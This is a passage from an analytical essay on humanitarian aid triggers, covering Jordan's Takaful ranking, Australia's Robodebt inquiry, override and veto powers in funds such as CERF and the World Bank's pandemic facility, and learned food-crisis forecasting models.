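The people most at risk of becoming crumple zones in humanitarian aid have more junior jobs. To a family that gets nothing, the agency's field worker may be the only visible part of the whole arrangement. A fund could also create one by accident. If an official had to approve each payment within the two minutes that CERF took for the Philippines, her name would be on a decision that she had no chance to judge. (Whether a slower review would improve the decision is a separate matter.)

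### A published rule and a closed meeting

A published rule is easier to scrutinise than a meeting behind closed doors. Anyone can compare the reading with the threshold, and critics can challenge the threshold before a crisis. Officials in a meeting can give reasons other than their real ones. For example, Bailey attributed the fast response to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2003 to the country's importance as an ally, a motive that a donor is unlikely to record in the minutes. With a rule, a donor who wants to favour an ally has to write the favour into the formula, where others can see it.

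"The index was 1.8 and the threshold was 2" is a poor answer to a farmer whose crop has died. It shows that staff followed the rule, but not why the rule should apply in a season when its result was plainly wrong. An official deciding in a meeting might at least have to look at the evidence and say why it wasn't enough.

In April 2016, Malawian officials had such evidence, but the policy obliged nobody to respond to it. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no predetermined process for reviewing a payout decision. The two sides then dealt with the dispute in private anyway. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat had refused a review, so the government had to make its case to the board. In September, a newspaper reported the finance minister as saying the parties had agreed on $4 million. ARC insists there was no negotiation, only an agreement to change the crop in the policy.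 Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed ARC to pay in order to protect the reputation of climate insurance.

So people may still use discretion when a contract doesn't provide for it, and they may do so without rules or records. Formulas aren't automatically public either. Six months after ARC announced the payout, Reeves still couldn't find a detailed public analysis of the model's results for Malawi.

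A fund could keep most of the benefits of a published rule and still give people reasons for its decisions. It would have to publish why it chose the threshold and require a named person to reply in writing to evidence that the index is wrong, even if the reply is a refusal to pay.

### Jordan's formula for households

Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan that the World Bank helps finance, uses a formula to select which households get help, while most triggers determine when help is sent. Their one relevant similarity is that people choose proxies for need beforehand, and the resulting number then determines how the money is allocated.

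Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, most of them with applicants. The National Aid Fund, the government agency in charge, first removes households that don't meet basic conditions. It then estimates the wealth of the rest from 57 weighted indicators and ranks them. The households it ranks poorest get between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month, and the others are told that they are "not among the poorest".

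Human Rights Watch found that several of the indicators measure poverty poorly. A family may look better off if it uses more water or electricity, or owns an old car it needs for fetching water. Household size counts only Jordanian citizens, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children appears to have a smaller family than she does. The form also rejects people whose declared expenses are too far above their income. One father earned 250 dinars a month and spent 140 on rent and 320 on everything else. The fund says expenses may exceed income by about 20 per cent, which would let him declare only 300 of the 460 dinars he spent. He eventually got the form accepted by lowering the expenses he declared to match his income, so the formula ranked him on figures he knew were false.

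In its reply to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most "redistributive and cost-effective" programmes for reducing poverty. The World Bank reports that, with its support, the number of households receiving monthly payments from the fund grew from 97,000 in 2018 to 220,000 in 2023. The fund said no single indicator would exclude a household, but acknowledged that owning a car less than five years old does so automatically. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the fund also says it visits homes to check the data and has a process for complaints and appeals.

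Both sides could be right, because the Bank is describing the programme's overall effect and the critics are describing individual cases. Interviews can show how the formula goes wrong, but not how often. The formula also isn't to blame for every household that went without, because the budget was too small to cover all the poor ones. Human Rights Watch notes that the government found around 580,000 households below the poverty line in 2022. Takaful paid 120,000, so even a perfect ranking would have refused about 460,000 poor households.

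The fund is more open to criticism over its duty to explain its decisions. It declined to disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, which it called internal and "constantly changing". An applicant can appeal by proving that she sold the car, but she can't argue that the formula gives cars too much weight if she doesn't know the weight. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to publish the weights for now and eventually replace the ranking with universal benefits, such as one for every child. Officials could explain such a benefit in one sentence, though it would cost more.

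### Australia's Robodebt inquiry

Australia went much further in finding out who was responsible for a failed rule. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme claimed money back from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It relied on income averaging, which treats income as if it were earned evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she receives benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits.

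The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

People had challenged the scheme successfully long before that. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal had rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, while the same calculation kept producing debts for other people. An appeals process can therefore provide remedies for years without anyone having to correct the rule.

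In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, with a budget of about A$30 million (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). The commission had to establish who had created the scheme, how and why, and how the government had handled warnings and complaints. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

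The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Witnesses said officials had ignored serious doubts about whether the scheme was lawful. In a sealed chapter of the commission's final report, Commissioner Holmes recommended referring individuals for civil action or criminal prosecution.

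Robodebt applied a simple arithmetic rule, as most triggers do, and the inquiry did not need to invoke Matthias's gap because people had chosen the method, received warnings and kept going. The case also supports Thompson's view that investigators can trace individual decisions through a large organisation if they have the power to demand documents and the time to read them.

Failed aid triggers rarely get that kind of scrutiny. People who received a debt notice knew the government had made a decision about them, and they could vote. A family that a drought trigger misses gets no letter and may not know it exists. The donors who paid for the trigger answer to voters in other countries.

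### What the law reaches

Such a family would find it very hard to sue. A CERF framework commits UN money to aid agencies, so it probably gives no household a legal right to payment. Even if it did, a 1946 convention protects the UN from lawsuits in national courts unless the UN waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes, but courts haven't treated this as a condition of immunity. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' compensation claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit. In 2016 the Secretary-General apologised for not having done enough, but no court had ordered a remedy.

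Only the parties to a parametric insurance contract can enforce it, and Malawi's farmers weren't parties. The contract also entitles the policyholder to the agreed calculation, even if it rests on a mistake. Until the two sides amended Malawi's policy, ARC could follow it exactly and owe nothing. Germany, one of ARC's backers, said publicly that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a trigger hasn't fired. Reeves, by contrast, wanted a reserve that pays when the index clearly misses a drought, with a process for reviewing refusals. Reviews would let the insurer correct mistakes, but they would also make its liabilities harder to predict and probably raise the premium.

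The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with automated benefits. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Authorities using these systems will have to assess the effects on people's rights and tell those affected that the system is involved in decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

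Few humanitarian triggers would come under these rules even if a European government ran them. A national drought trigger doesn't assess individual people. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by humans, as most triggers do and Robodebt's averaging probably did. But EU data protection law limits decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them, whether the computer uses a learned model or simple division.

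## When should a person be able to overrule the trigger?

In April 2016 officials in Malawi could see ruined crops that the drought model had missed, but nobody had the authority to pay out based on what they saw. Giving someone that authority could fix such errors, but it would also let them ignore the model when it was right. In 2011 most of the people who could have sent money to Somalia used their discretion to wait.

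A person can overrule the trigger with a release override, which sends money even though the trigger has not fired, or with a veto, which stops money even though it has. A release override can prevent missed crises but risks adding false alarms, and a veto has the opposite trade-off. A fund may therefore have good reason to grant one power and refuse the other.

Redesigning a trigger between seasons changes the index or threshold for future cases. After Typhoon Paeng struck the Philippines in 2022, the Philippine Red Cross held a workshop where participants said the trigger was too high, according to the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation. Lowering it might help people in later typhoons, but it would not help anyone the old trigger had already missed. A redesign can act like an override, however, when it applies to a season that is already over. When African Risk Capacity changed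 the type of maize in Malawi's policy, the change had the same effect as a late override to release funds.

### Paying without a firing

The Red Cross overrode a trigger in this way the first time it activated an early action protocol, its equivalent of a CERF framework, in Africa. Mozambique's protocol required a forecast, three days ahead, of winds of 120 km/h at landfall. On 27 December 2020 the forecast for Storm Chalane was 117 km/h. The Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* describes how Red Cross staff and government officials decided to act anyway. The national weather service had warned that the storm could strengthen quickly before landfall, as earlier cyclones had done without the models predicting it. Chalane was also heading for an area still rebuilding after Cyclone Idai in 2019.

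The weather service's warning was the better reason to overrule the trigger, because it was new information about this storm. Everyone had known for over a year that the area was vulnerable, so the designers could have set a lower threshold for it before the season.

Chalane did less damage than forecast, which would normally make the activation a false alarm. But the 1,500 households that received help could reinforce their houses again and treat their water when Cyclone Eloise threatened the same districts a few weeks later. The two Red Cross advisers who wrote the account think the decision was worth it, though they work for organisations that took part in it.

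The IFRC's *Philippines* reports a smaller exception for Typhoon Paeng. The damage forecast had reached the trigger, but less time remained than the protocol required. The federation released the money anyway, after local branches confirmed they could still act.

CERF can help people its triggers miss without anyone overruling the trigger, because it also has an ordinary emergency procedure. When Cyclone Remal hit Bangladesh in 2024, it didn't meet the framework's threshold. CERF sent $7.5 million once the damage was clear, in half the usual time, because agencies could adapt projects they had already planned. Later that year, Typhoon Man-yi set off the Philippine framework's readiness trigger, but the action trigger didn't fire in time. CERF and the agencies then used the $7 million set aside for early action for relief after the storm, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How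 OCHA’s anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*. With this kind of backup, people can still get aid when a trigger misses a crisis, though later.

Officials have also sent money early where no trigger existed. In 2022, forecasts for South Sudan indicated a serious risk of catastrophic flooding but weren't reliable enough for a formal framework, according to the Feinstein International Center (2023). OCHA's *United Nations releases US$19 million to help people in South Sudan* reports that CERF and a fund for South Sudan released the money before the floods, with $15 million coming from CERF. Mozambique's cyclone framework wasn't finished when Cyclone Chido approached in December 2024. Two days before landfall, the Emergency Relief Coordinator in effect wrote a trigger for that one storm by approving $4 million on condition that the wind stayed dangerously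 strong. It did, and CERF made the fastest rapid-response allocation in its history.

A fund can also let a government decide. In December 2025 the IFRC released money for floods in Mozambique because the national disaster agency had declared an activation. The IFRC had never activated a protocol this way before, and it had changed its procedures to allow it (Anticipation Hub's *Partners in Mozambique act in anticipation of floods*). The agency had its own thresholds, so the Red Cross was partly replacing one rule with another. Before Cyclone Gezani in February 2026, the Red Cross again followed a government declaration but carried out only selected "no regret" actions, which are worth taking even if the storm turns away (Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions*). Carrying out part of a plan is useful when officials doubt a forecast but don't want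 to ignore it.

### Stopping a payment

Red Cross protocols often include a "stop mechanism", which is usually another rule rather than a veto. If an updated forecast no longer predicts the disaster, staff stop any remaining work. The later this happens, the less money it saves, because families keep any cash they have already received. Splitting a trigger into two stages gives similar protection. In Nepal, CERF encouraged agencies to take as little as 5 per cent of the money on an early readiness forecast and the rest only when a second trigger fired.

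Nepal's flood framework also had a real veto, which people there called a stop mechanism too. It let the office of the UN's senior official in the country pause an activation after the thresholds had been met. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* (Scott, 2023) describes how the office used this power in 2022. Some of those involved suspected a false alarm, so the office consulted the World Food Programme, the national weather service and CERF, and then paused the activation. The water receded after two hours. A small flood followed, but it affected only one of the municipalities in the scheme.

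The veto was valuable partly because CERF had set aside enough money for only one activation, so a false alarm could use up the money needed for a later flood. When a larger flood threatened western Nepal that October, the fund released $3.2 million, and WFP gave cash to 12,275 households. If the pause came earlier in the year, as seems likely, paying out for the small flood would have left nothing for these families. The veto was also useful because the forecasts were poor (some of Scott's interviewees put the accuracy of local ones at about 30 per cent) and officials could check the river within hours.

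Mozambique's cyclone framework has a more limited veto. According to OCHA's *Mozambique* (2025), a payment can be triggered by forecasts or by more than 120 mm of rain over three days around landfall. When rainfall alone triggers the payment, either the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator or the CERF secretariat can stop it within 48 hours of landfall if they judge that the impact isn't severe enough. Nobody can stop a payment triggered by a forecast. This limit seems sensible because officials can look at the damage after landfall, whereas beforehand they would only have their own prediction to weigh against the forecast.

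Somalia's first framework had no clear procedure for stopping a payment. Officials designed it for drought, but its trigger used projected hunger from any cause. In 2020, locusts, floods and COVID-19 pushed the projected share of the population in IPC Phase 3 or worse to 22 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold. Gettliffe (2021), in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, reports uncertainty over whether to release money meant for drought. OCHA released $15 million, partly on the principle that a trigger should make action the default. Agencies then struggled to adapt activities planned for a drought. A veto would have kept money from people at risk of hunger, whatever the cause, so clear authority to change the plan would have been more useful.

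### The World Bank's pandemic facility

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility is the best-known attempt to combine a strict rule with human discretion. The Bank launched it in 2016, after donors responded slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An "insurance window" could pay the world's poorest countries up to $425 million from bonds and insurance contracts, but only if an outbreak met every condition. A "cash window" held donors' money for outbreaks that did not qualify, and a steering body decided how to spend it. Australia, Germany and Japan had votes on that body, while WHO and the Bank could only advise.

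The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives these conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the Bank's poorer member countries.
- At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.
- Laboratory confirmation of more than 20 per cent of cases.
- At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries.
- Exponential growth in cases in the poorer member countries, as calculated by an outside company, AIR Worldwide.

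Ebola payouts also had a cross-border condition. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began in North Kivu in August 2018 and lasted until 2020. When confirmed deaths reached 170, Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths* reported that 250 would result in a payout. By the time GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, the outbreak had killed 2,169 people and the insurance had paid nothing, reportedly because too few people had died in any other country. Michael Bennett, of the World Bank, told the journalist Karin Strohecker that the Bank had structured the bonds for cross-border events.

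The cash window did pay $11.4 million for an earlier Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the one in North Kivu. One instalment of $10 million went out within three days of the steering body's approval in May 2019, according to the World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) released an additional $10 million* (2019). But those three days don't include the time people spent deciding. The steering body had approved the larger grant that included this instalment in February, about six months after the outbreak began.

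Madhav and colleagues defend the lack of an insurance payout on the grounds that the designers had chosen to cover epidemics that spread across borders. They think critics should have challenged that choice and not just the trigger. This is a fair defence of the contract, but the outbreak was no milder for Congolese patients than it would have been if it had also spread to another country.

COVID-19 spread across borders almost immediately, but the insurance was still slow. The 12-week condition alone ruled out a payment before late March, counting from China's first report to WHO on 31 December 2019. The growth condition first held for the week beginning 31 March, but AIR needed the following week's data to confirm this. On 17 April 2020, AIR reported that the outbreak had met all the conditions. Ten days later, the steering body allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about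 $3.1 million each.

Madhav and colleagues say the trigger was met about five weeks after WHO declared an international emergency, which they date to 11 March. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The gap was therefore just over 11 weeks, about six weeks longer than they report.

People caused much of the later delay. The fund had received all the money by 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, but the last transfers weren't complete until 30 September. The Bank's list of cash payments includes only the two Ebola outbreaks, so people didn't use their discretion to send early money for COVID-19 either.

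Critics focused on the trigger's slowness and the investors' profits. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response*, the economist Olga Jonas, formerly of the World Bank, said the design "waits for people to die", and the Bank's former chief economist Lawrence Summers called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". The article also cites a 2019 paper in which Clare Wenham concluded that the bonds served investors more than global health.

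The facility's defenders can point out that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. Artemis adds that critics often overlook its purpose of responding to global threats. Madhav and colleagues say no existing fund could have met the full cost of COVID-19, so the fairer test is whether the payout added to other funding. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, calls the design meticulous but blames the growth condition for much of its slowness and complexity. He thinks the trigger might easily not have fired if WHO's case counts had followed a slightly different path. The good financial result came from a single firing, three months before the insurance was due to expire on 15 July 2020. The Bank didn't renew the insurance, and the facility closed on 30 April 2021.

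If someone had been able to release the insurance money for Ebola in North Kivu in 2019, any money spent there would have been unavailable for COVID-19 in 2020. The Bank's terms imply that $150 million of the COVID-19 payout came from the class of bonds and contracts that also covered Ebola. (Madhav and colleagues attribute the whole payout to the other class, but only 16.67 per cent of its $275 million, or $45.84 million, was available for a coronavirus.) Investors would also have demanded a higher price, or refused to take part, if officials could spend their money on an outbreak that didn't meet the conditions. The Bank limited discretionary spending to a separate cash fund, which let it respond to Ebola without breaking the contract.

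### When each power reduces the harm

The invented drought district from earlier can show when an override is worth having. In 100 seasons, its original trigger missed 6 droughts and raised 8 false alarms. Counting each missed drought as five false alarms gives an error score of 38.

Suppose an official can release aid when the trigger hasn't fired, and she catches 4 of the 6 missed crises but adds 6 false alarms. If a missed crisis counts as 5 and a false alarm as 1, the weighted error total falls from 38 to 2 × 5 + 14 = 24. If she instead has a veto, and stops 5 of the 8 false alarms but also 3 of the 14 correct firings, the total rises from 38 to 9 × 5 + 3 = 48. If she has both powers and never vetoes her own releases, the total is 5 × 5 + 9 = 34.

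| Arrangement | Missed crises | False alarms | Firings or releases | Cost if a missed crisis counts 1 | Cost if it counts 5 | Cost if it counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 6 | 8 | 22 | 14 | 38 | 68 |
| With release override | 2 | 14 | 32 | 16 | 24 | 34 |
| With veto | 9 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 48 | 93 |
| With both | 5 | 9 | 24 | 14 | 34 | 59 |

Let w be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed crisis. If a release override catches c crises and adds a false alarms, it reduces the cost when

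wc > a, or w > a/c

If a veto stops s false alarms and blocks b correct firings, it reduces the cost when

s > wb, or w < s/b

In this district, the release override helps if w is above 6/4, or 1.5, and the veto helps if w is below 5/3, or about 1.67. When w is 1, the veto reduces the weighted total from 14 to 12 and the release override raises it to 16, the opposite of their effects when w is 5. An official who fears blame for waste may be setting w at 1 without saying so.

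The official can apply the same principle to a single season. If she thinks the probability of a severe drought is p, withholding money has an expected cost of pw, and paying has an expected cost of 1 − p. She should therefore pay if

p > 1/(1 + w)

At a weight of 5, she should pay whenever the probability of drought is above one in six. Four of the 10 seasons in which she released money turned out to be droughts, so those releases were worthwhile on average. But 3 of the 8 firings she vetoed were also real droughts. She was right that those firings were more doubtful than usual, since 14 of all 22 firings were real, but she was wrong to think that doubt was enough. To justify a veto at this weight, she needs to be more than five-sixths sure that the alarm is false.

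The fund should also ask whether moving the threshold would bring the same benefit. The loose threshold caught 4 more droughts but added 22 false alarms, while the release override caught 4 more and added only 6. The official clearly has information that the index lacks. But her 10 extra payments raise the total from 22 to 32, so a fund that pays the same sum each time needs about 45 per cent more money.

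It would take a long time to learn how good she is. Suppose exactly one in six of the firings she stops is real, so that her veto makes no difference to the cost on average. There would still be about a 13 per cent chance that 3 or more of her 8 vetoes blocked aid in a real drought. Even with a century of records from this district, we couldn't firmly distinguish a harmful veto from a harmless one.

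### How good are people at overruling models?

Researchers have learned more from employers and courts, which make many similar decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. New employees stayed about 15 per cent longer after the test was introduced. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Their hires should have been better if managers overruled the test because they knew something useful.

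The researchers didn't randomly assign managers to overrule the test, and employees who stay longer aren't necessarily better. Still, the result is hard to explain if the managers made most of their exceptions because they knew more than the test could measure.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so judges had similar defendants, but some freed many more than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate what detained defendants would have done if freed, which nobody can observe. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent, who beat the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant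 information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which a judge saw a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Seeing the score didn't make the bail decisions more accurate, but following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. So whether overruling a model helps depends on the model as well as the person.

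Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People apparently find it hard to tell when to defer to the AI.

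No comparable study of aid officials seems to exist, and they differ from managers and judges. The algorithms in these studies used data on individual people and their past outcomes, while an aid trigger may depend on one or two weather readings. An official who can telephone a flooded district is therefore more likely to know something important that the index leaves out. Officials in Nepal also consulted three organisations, which a judge with a full court list can't do. But judges see hundreds of cases, so a court could in principle find out which 10 per cent to trust, whereas an aid official might overrule a trigger once in her career. In a drought, as in a bail case, she may also overreact to a vivid story, such as last year's famine or last year's wasted payment.

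In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence makes governments more willing to use faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it before the public or its representatives approve its use.

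A humanitarian fund could follow this advice cheaply by asking officials each season to record what they would have done, before giving anyone an override. It could then compare their answers with what the trigger did and what actually happened. Combining records from many countries would help, though there might still be too few to judge any one official.

### How to keep the promise credible

Even a well-informed override weakens the commitment to pay. A trigger keeps donors from waiting for one another by making payment the default. A veto gives every reluctant donor someone to lobby and gives a nervous official a reason to ask for another forecast. An agency that expects a veto may also put off hiring trucks until it's sure the money will come, losing some of the time the trigger was meant to save.

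A release override can bring back the Samaritan's dilemma, with governments buying too little insurance because they expect a rescue whenever a trigger fails to fire. Officials will also find it harder to refuse each near miss. If they pay for a storm forecast at 117 km/h when the threshold is 120, someone whose storm was forecast at 115 may ask for payment the next year. Scott's interviewees worried about political influence, about running out of money and about people concluding that triggers were unreliable. Most thought clear protocols could manage these risks by specifying who may overrule the trigger, in what circumstances, on what information and after consulting whom. They were comfortable with the UN official's role in Nepal partly because that official's office receives no CERF money.

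Requiring written reasons makes it harder to use an override as a favour. The most useful thing to record is the official's estimate of the chance of a severe crisis, made before anyone knows the outcome. Anyone could then compare it with the probability above which the fund has said payment is worthwhile. If the fund treats a missed crisis as being as bad as 5 false alarms, that threshold is about 17 per cent. An official who vetoes a payment while putting the risk at 30 per cent has broken the fund's policy, even if the rains turn out well.

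A deadline stops a veto from becoming an indefinite delay, as long as the money goes out when no one responds in time. Mozambique's 48-hour limit works this way. That limit would be too long for a forecast-based trigger with three days' notice, where a fund could probably pause for only a few hours. A release override needs a deadline too, because after a certain point the fund is providing ordinary relief.

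A capped reserve limits the cost of releases and protects money that the fund has promised elsewhere. The pandemic facility's cash window protected its insurance window in this way. Madhav and colleagues want such a reserve to have detailed rules on its purpose and on who decides, perhaps with a minimum condition such as a set number of laboratory-confirmed deaths. They also suggest topping it up with unspent money from false alarms, though they expect this to be politically difficult. The cap is a compromise because a small reserve may run out in a year with several missed crises, while governments may be tempted to count on a large one.

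If the reasons were published later, for instance at the end of the season, officials could consult frankly while a storm was approaching and would still have to answer for their decision. The published record should include override requests that officials refused. Otherwise it would include Chalane but omit any storm that was forecast to be just below the threshold and that nobody acted on.

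## How do fixed triggers differ from learned models and AI agents?

An override brings human judgement back into a decision that a fund had handed to a fixed rule. A fund could also try to improve its decisions with a more sophisticated system, such as a model trained on past food crises, a model that ranks people by poverty, or an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through software tools. People call all of these AI, but each differs from a rainfall threshold in its own way, so a lesson from triggers may apply to one but not another.

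Four practical questions help to compare fixed triggers, learned models and AI agents. Can an outsider recompute the system's answer? Can designers backtest the system? Does retraining it on newer data change its answers? Can it influence what it measures?

### A rule anyone can recompute

An outsider with the same data should get the same answer from the Somali Red Crescent's drought trigger. HeiGIT's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia* sets out the calculation in 15 steps. Mapping software can run nine of them automatically, but a person can also do all 15 by hand.

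The data are harder to check. The trigger used food-insecurity classifications from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) until their availability changed, and its designers then switched to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). So even a fixed trigger can change without retraining. The IPC's analysts also agree on their figures in private, so an outsider can check the arithmetic but not the judgement behind them.

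CERF's first framework for Somalia had the same limitation. Analysts had to project that more than 20 per cent of people would be in Phase 3 or worse, and also either a further 5 per cent increase in Phase 3 or 2.5 per cent of people in Phase 4 or worse. The framework fired in June 2020 and again in February 2021, according to the Anticipation Hub. Anyone with the projections could check them against the rule. OCHA also publishes framework summaries and reports on its models, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What is anticipatory action?* lists them by country.

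According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data science*, CERF has paid out more than $100 million since 2020 on triggers of this general kind that OCHA and its data centre developed. Once a trigger fires, nobody normally has to decide whether that particular crisis deserves the money, though people did argue over that in Somalia in 2020.

A published formula can still be a poor one. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a system that estimates every week how likely each of 43 countries is to face a food crisis, an emergency or a famine within 90 days. It combines six signals, including rainfall, conflict and cereal prices. It isn't a learned model, because Pedersen chose the coefficients himself, based on other research and 87 past cases, but he plans to re-estimate them as outcomes come in.

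Because he published the coefficients, a reader can reproduce the result with a calculator. Take an invented country in IPC Phase 3, which counts as 0.5 on the formula's scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every other signal is at 0.4 and none is unusually high for the region. The combined stress score is then 0.425, and the formula gives

−2.10 + (5.80 × 0.425) + (2.40 × 0.5) + (1.20 + 0.90 + 1.10 + 0.60) × 0.4 = 3.085

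The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−3.085), converts this to a 96 per cent chance of Phase 3 or worse. An expert who thought that was too high could name the coefficient she would change.

There is little evidence yet that the formula works, as Pedersen acknowledges. It flagged all four past emergencies he tried, but he had picked severe, well-documented ones and set the coefficients knowing about them. On about 17 of the 87 cases, it achieved a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pedersen calls this consistent with chance. That isn't quite right, because his 95 per cent interval starts at 0.63, but he had drawn on the same 87 cases to set the coefficients, so the result shows little either way. CERES is advisory, and no funding trigger depends on it. (Pedersen's company sells subscriptions to it.)

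### Learned forecasts of food crises

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to predict whether a district would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later. The data covered 80 countries between 2007 and 2024, and the inputs included rainfall, food prices, conflict and displacement.

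The researchers tested each model on a four-month period that came after its training data, then moved the period forward and repeated the test. This is a stricter backtest than fitting a formula to every known drought, because the model hasn't learned from the outcomes in the test period. They acknowledge that some inputs may contain a little information from after the forecast date, because they filled gaps in the economic data using the whole series.

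Their main measure combines precision, the share of warnings that prove right, with recall, the share of crises that the warnings catch. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one with no skill scores about the same as the share of cases that are crises. In districts whose status had changed at some point, the best model scored 0.87 against IPC classifications and 0.84 against FEWS NET's. It also beat the assumption that a district will stay as it was at the last assessment.

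A high score is easier to get where crises are common. In Afghanistan, one model scored 0.963 against the IPC but only 0.404 against FEWS NET. Crises made up 90.7 per cent of the IPC cases and 29.3 per cent of the FEWS NET cases, so a forecaster with no skill would have scored about 0.907 and 0.293 respectively. The model beat that baseline by 5.6 points on the IPC data, where it could have gained at most 9.3, and by 11.1 points on the FEWS NET data. Plenty of data didn't guarantee a high score, since the model scored only 0.429 in Nigeria, which had over 11,000 IPC test cases.

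The models did worst at forecasting emergencies, meaning Phase 4 or worse, and escalations, in which a district moves into crisis or gets worse. Machefer and colleagues judged neither set of forecasts satisfactory. These cases were rare, making up less than 5 per cent of the data in half of the test periods. They are also the cases a fund most needs to predict if it wants to pay before a crisis begins. A correct forecast that South Sudan will remain in crisis is of limited use to such a fund.

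Another problem is that the models learn from analysts' classifications, and Michelson and colleagues found that IPC analysts seem to undercount hunger when the evidence conflicts. A model that predicted those classifications perfectly would reproduce the undercount. The number of monthly records also exaggerates the amount of evidence. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset created for this kind of work, in which an IPC classification that is valid for four months appears four times.

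Outsiders can check the 2026 forecasts because the code and data are open, though this takes more expertise than checking a published threshold. Retraining a model can also change who gets money, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a fund pays when a model estimates the risk of crisis at 60 per cent or more. A district at 62 per cent qualifies, but if the retrained model gives 57 per cent for the same conditions, the district gets nothing. The fund could prevent this by freezing the model for the life of the framework, but then it couldn't correct the model's mistakes during that time.

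Successful aid can also distort a model that is trained on the results. In the earlier example, early aid prevented hunger in 12 of 20 seasons that would all have been severe without it. A model retrained on those seasons might predict hunger in only 40 per cent of such droughts, and the fund would stop paying. The 2025 dataset marks where analysts recorded aid, which would let modellers correct for some of this.

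Machefer and colleagues have so far only proposed that forecasts like theirs could trigger early funding, after joint design with aid agencies, but some triggers already use learned forecasts of physical hazards. In Nigeria, Google's flood forecast alone can trigger the release of CERF money. Machefer and colleagues cite the debate over Google's flood model as a warning about using such systems without continuous oversight, reproducibility and expert input. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data requirements for anticipatory action*, designers built a typhoon impact model for the Philippines from records of past housing damage. If that counts as learning, and if the trigger still used the model in 2025, a learned forecast helped release CERF's payment to the country that year.

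### What became of the Famine Action Mechanism

The Famine Action Mechanism was the most prominent plan to release famine funding based on forecasts from a learned model. The World Bank (2018) announced it on 23 September 2018 with the UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. NDTV reported that the technology companies would help build Artemis, a set of models that would use machine learning to forecast worsening food crises. The mechanism would then trigger funding arranged in advance.

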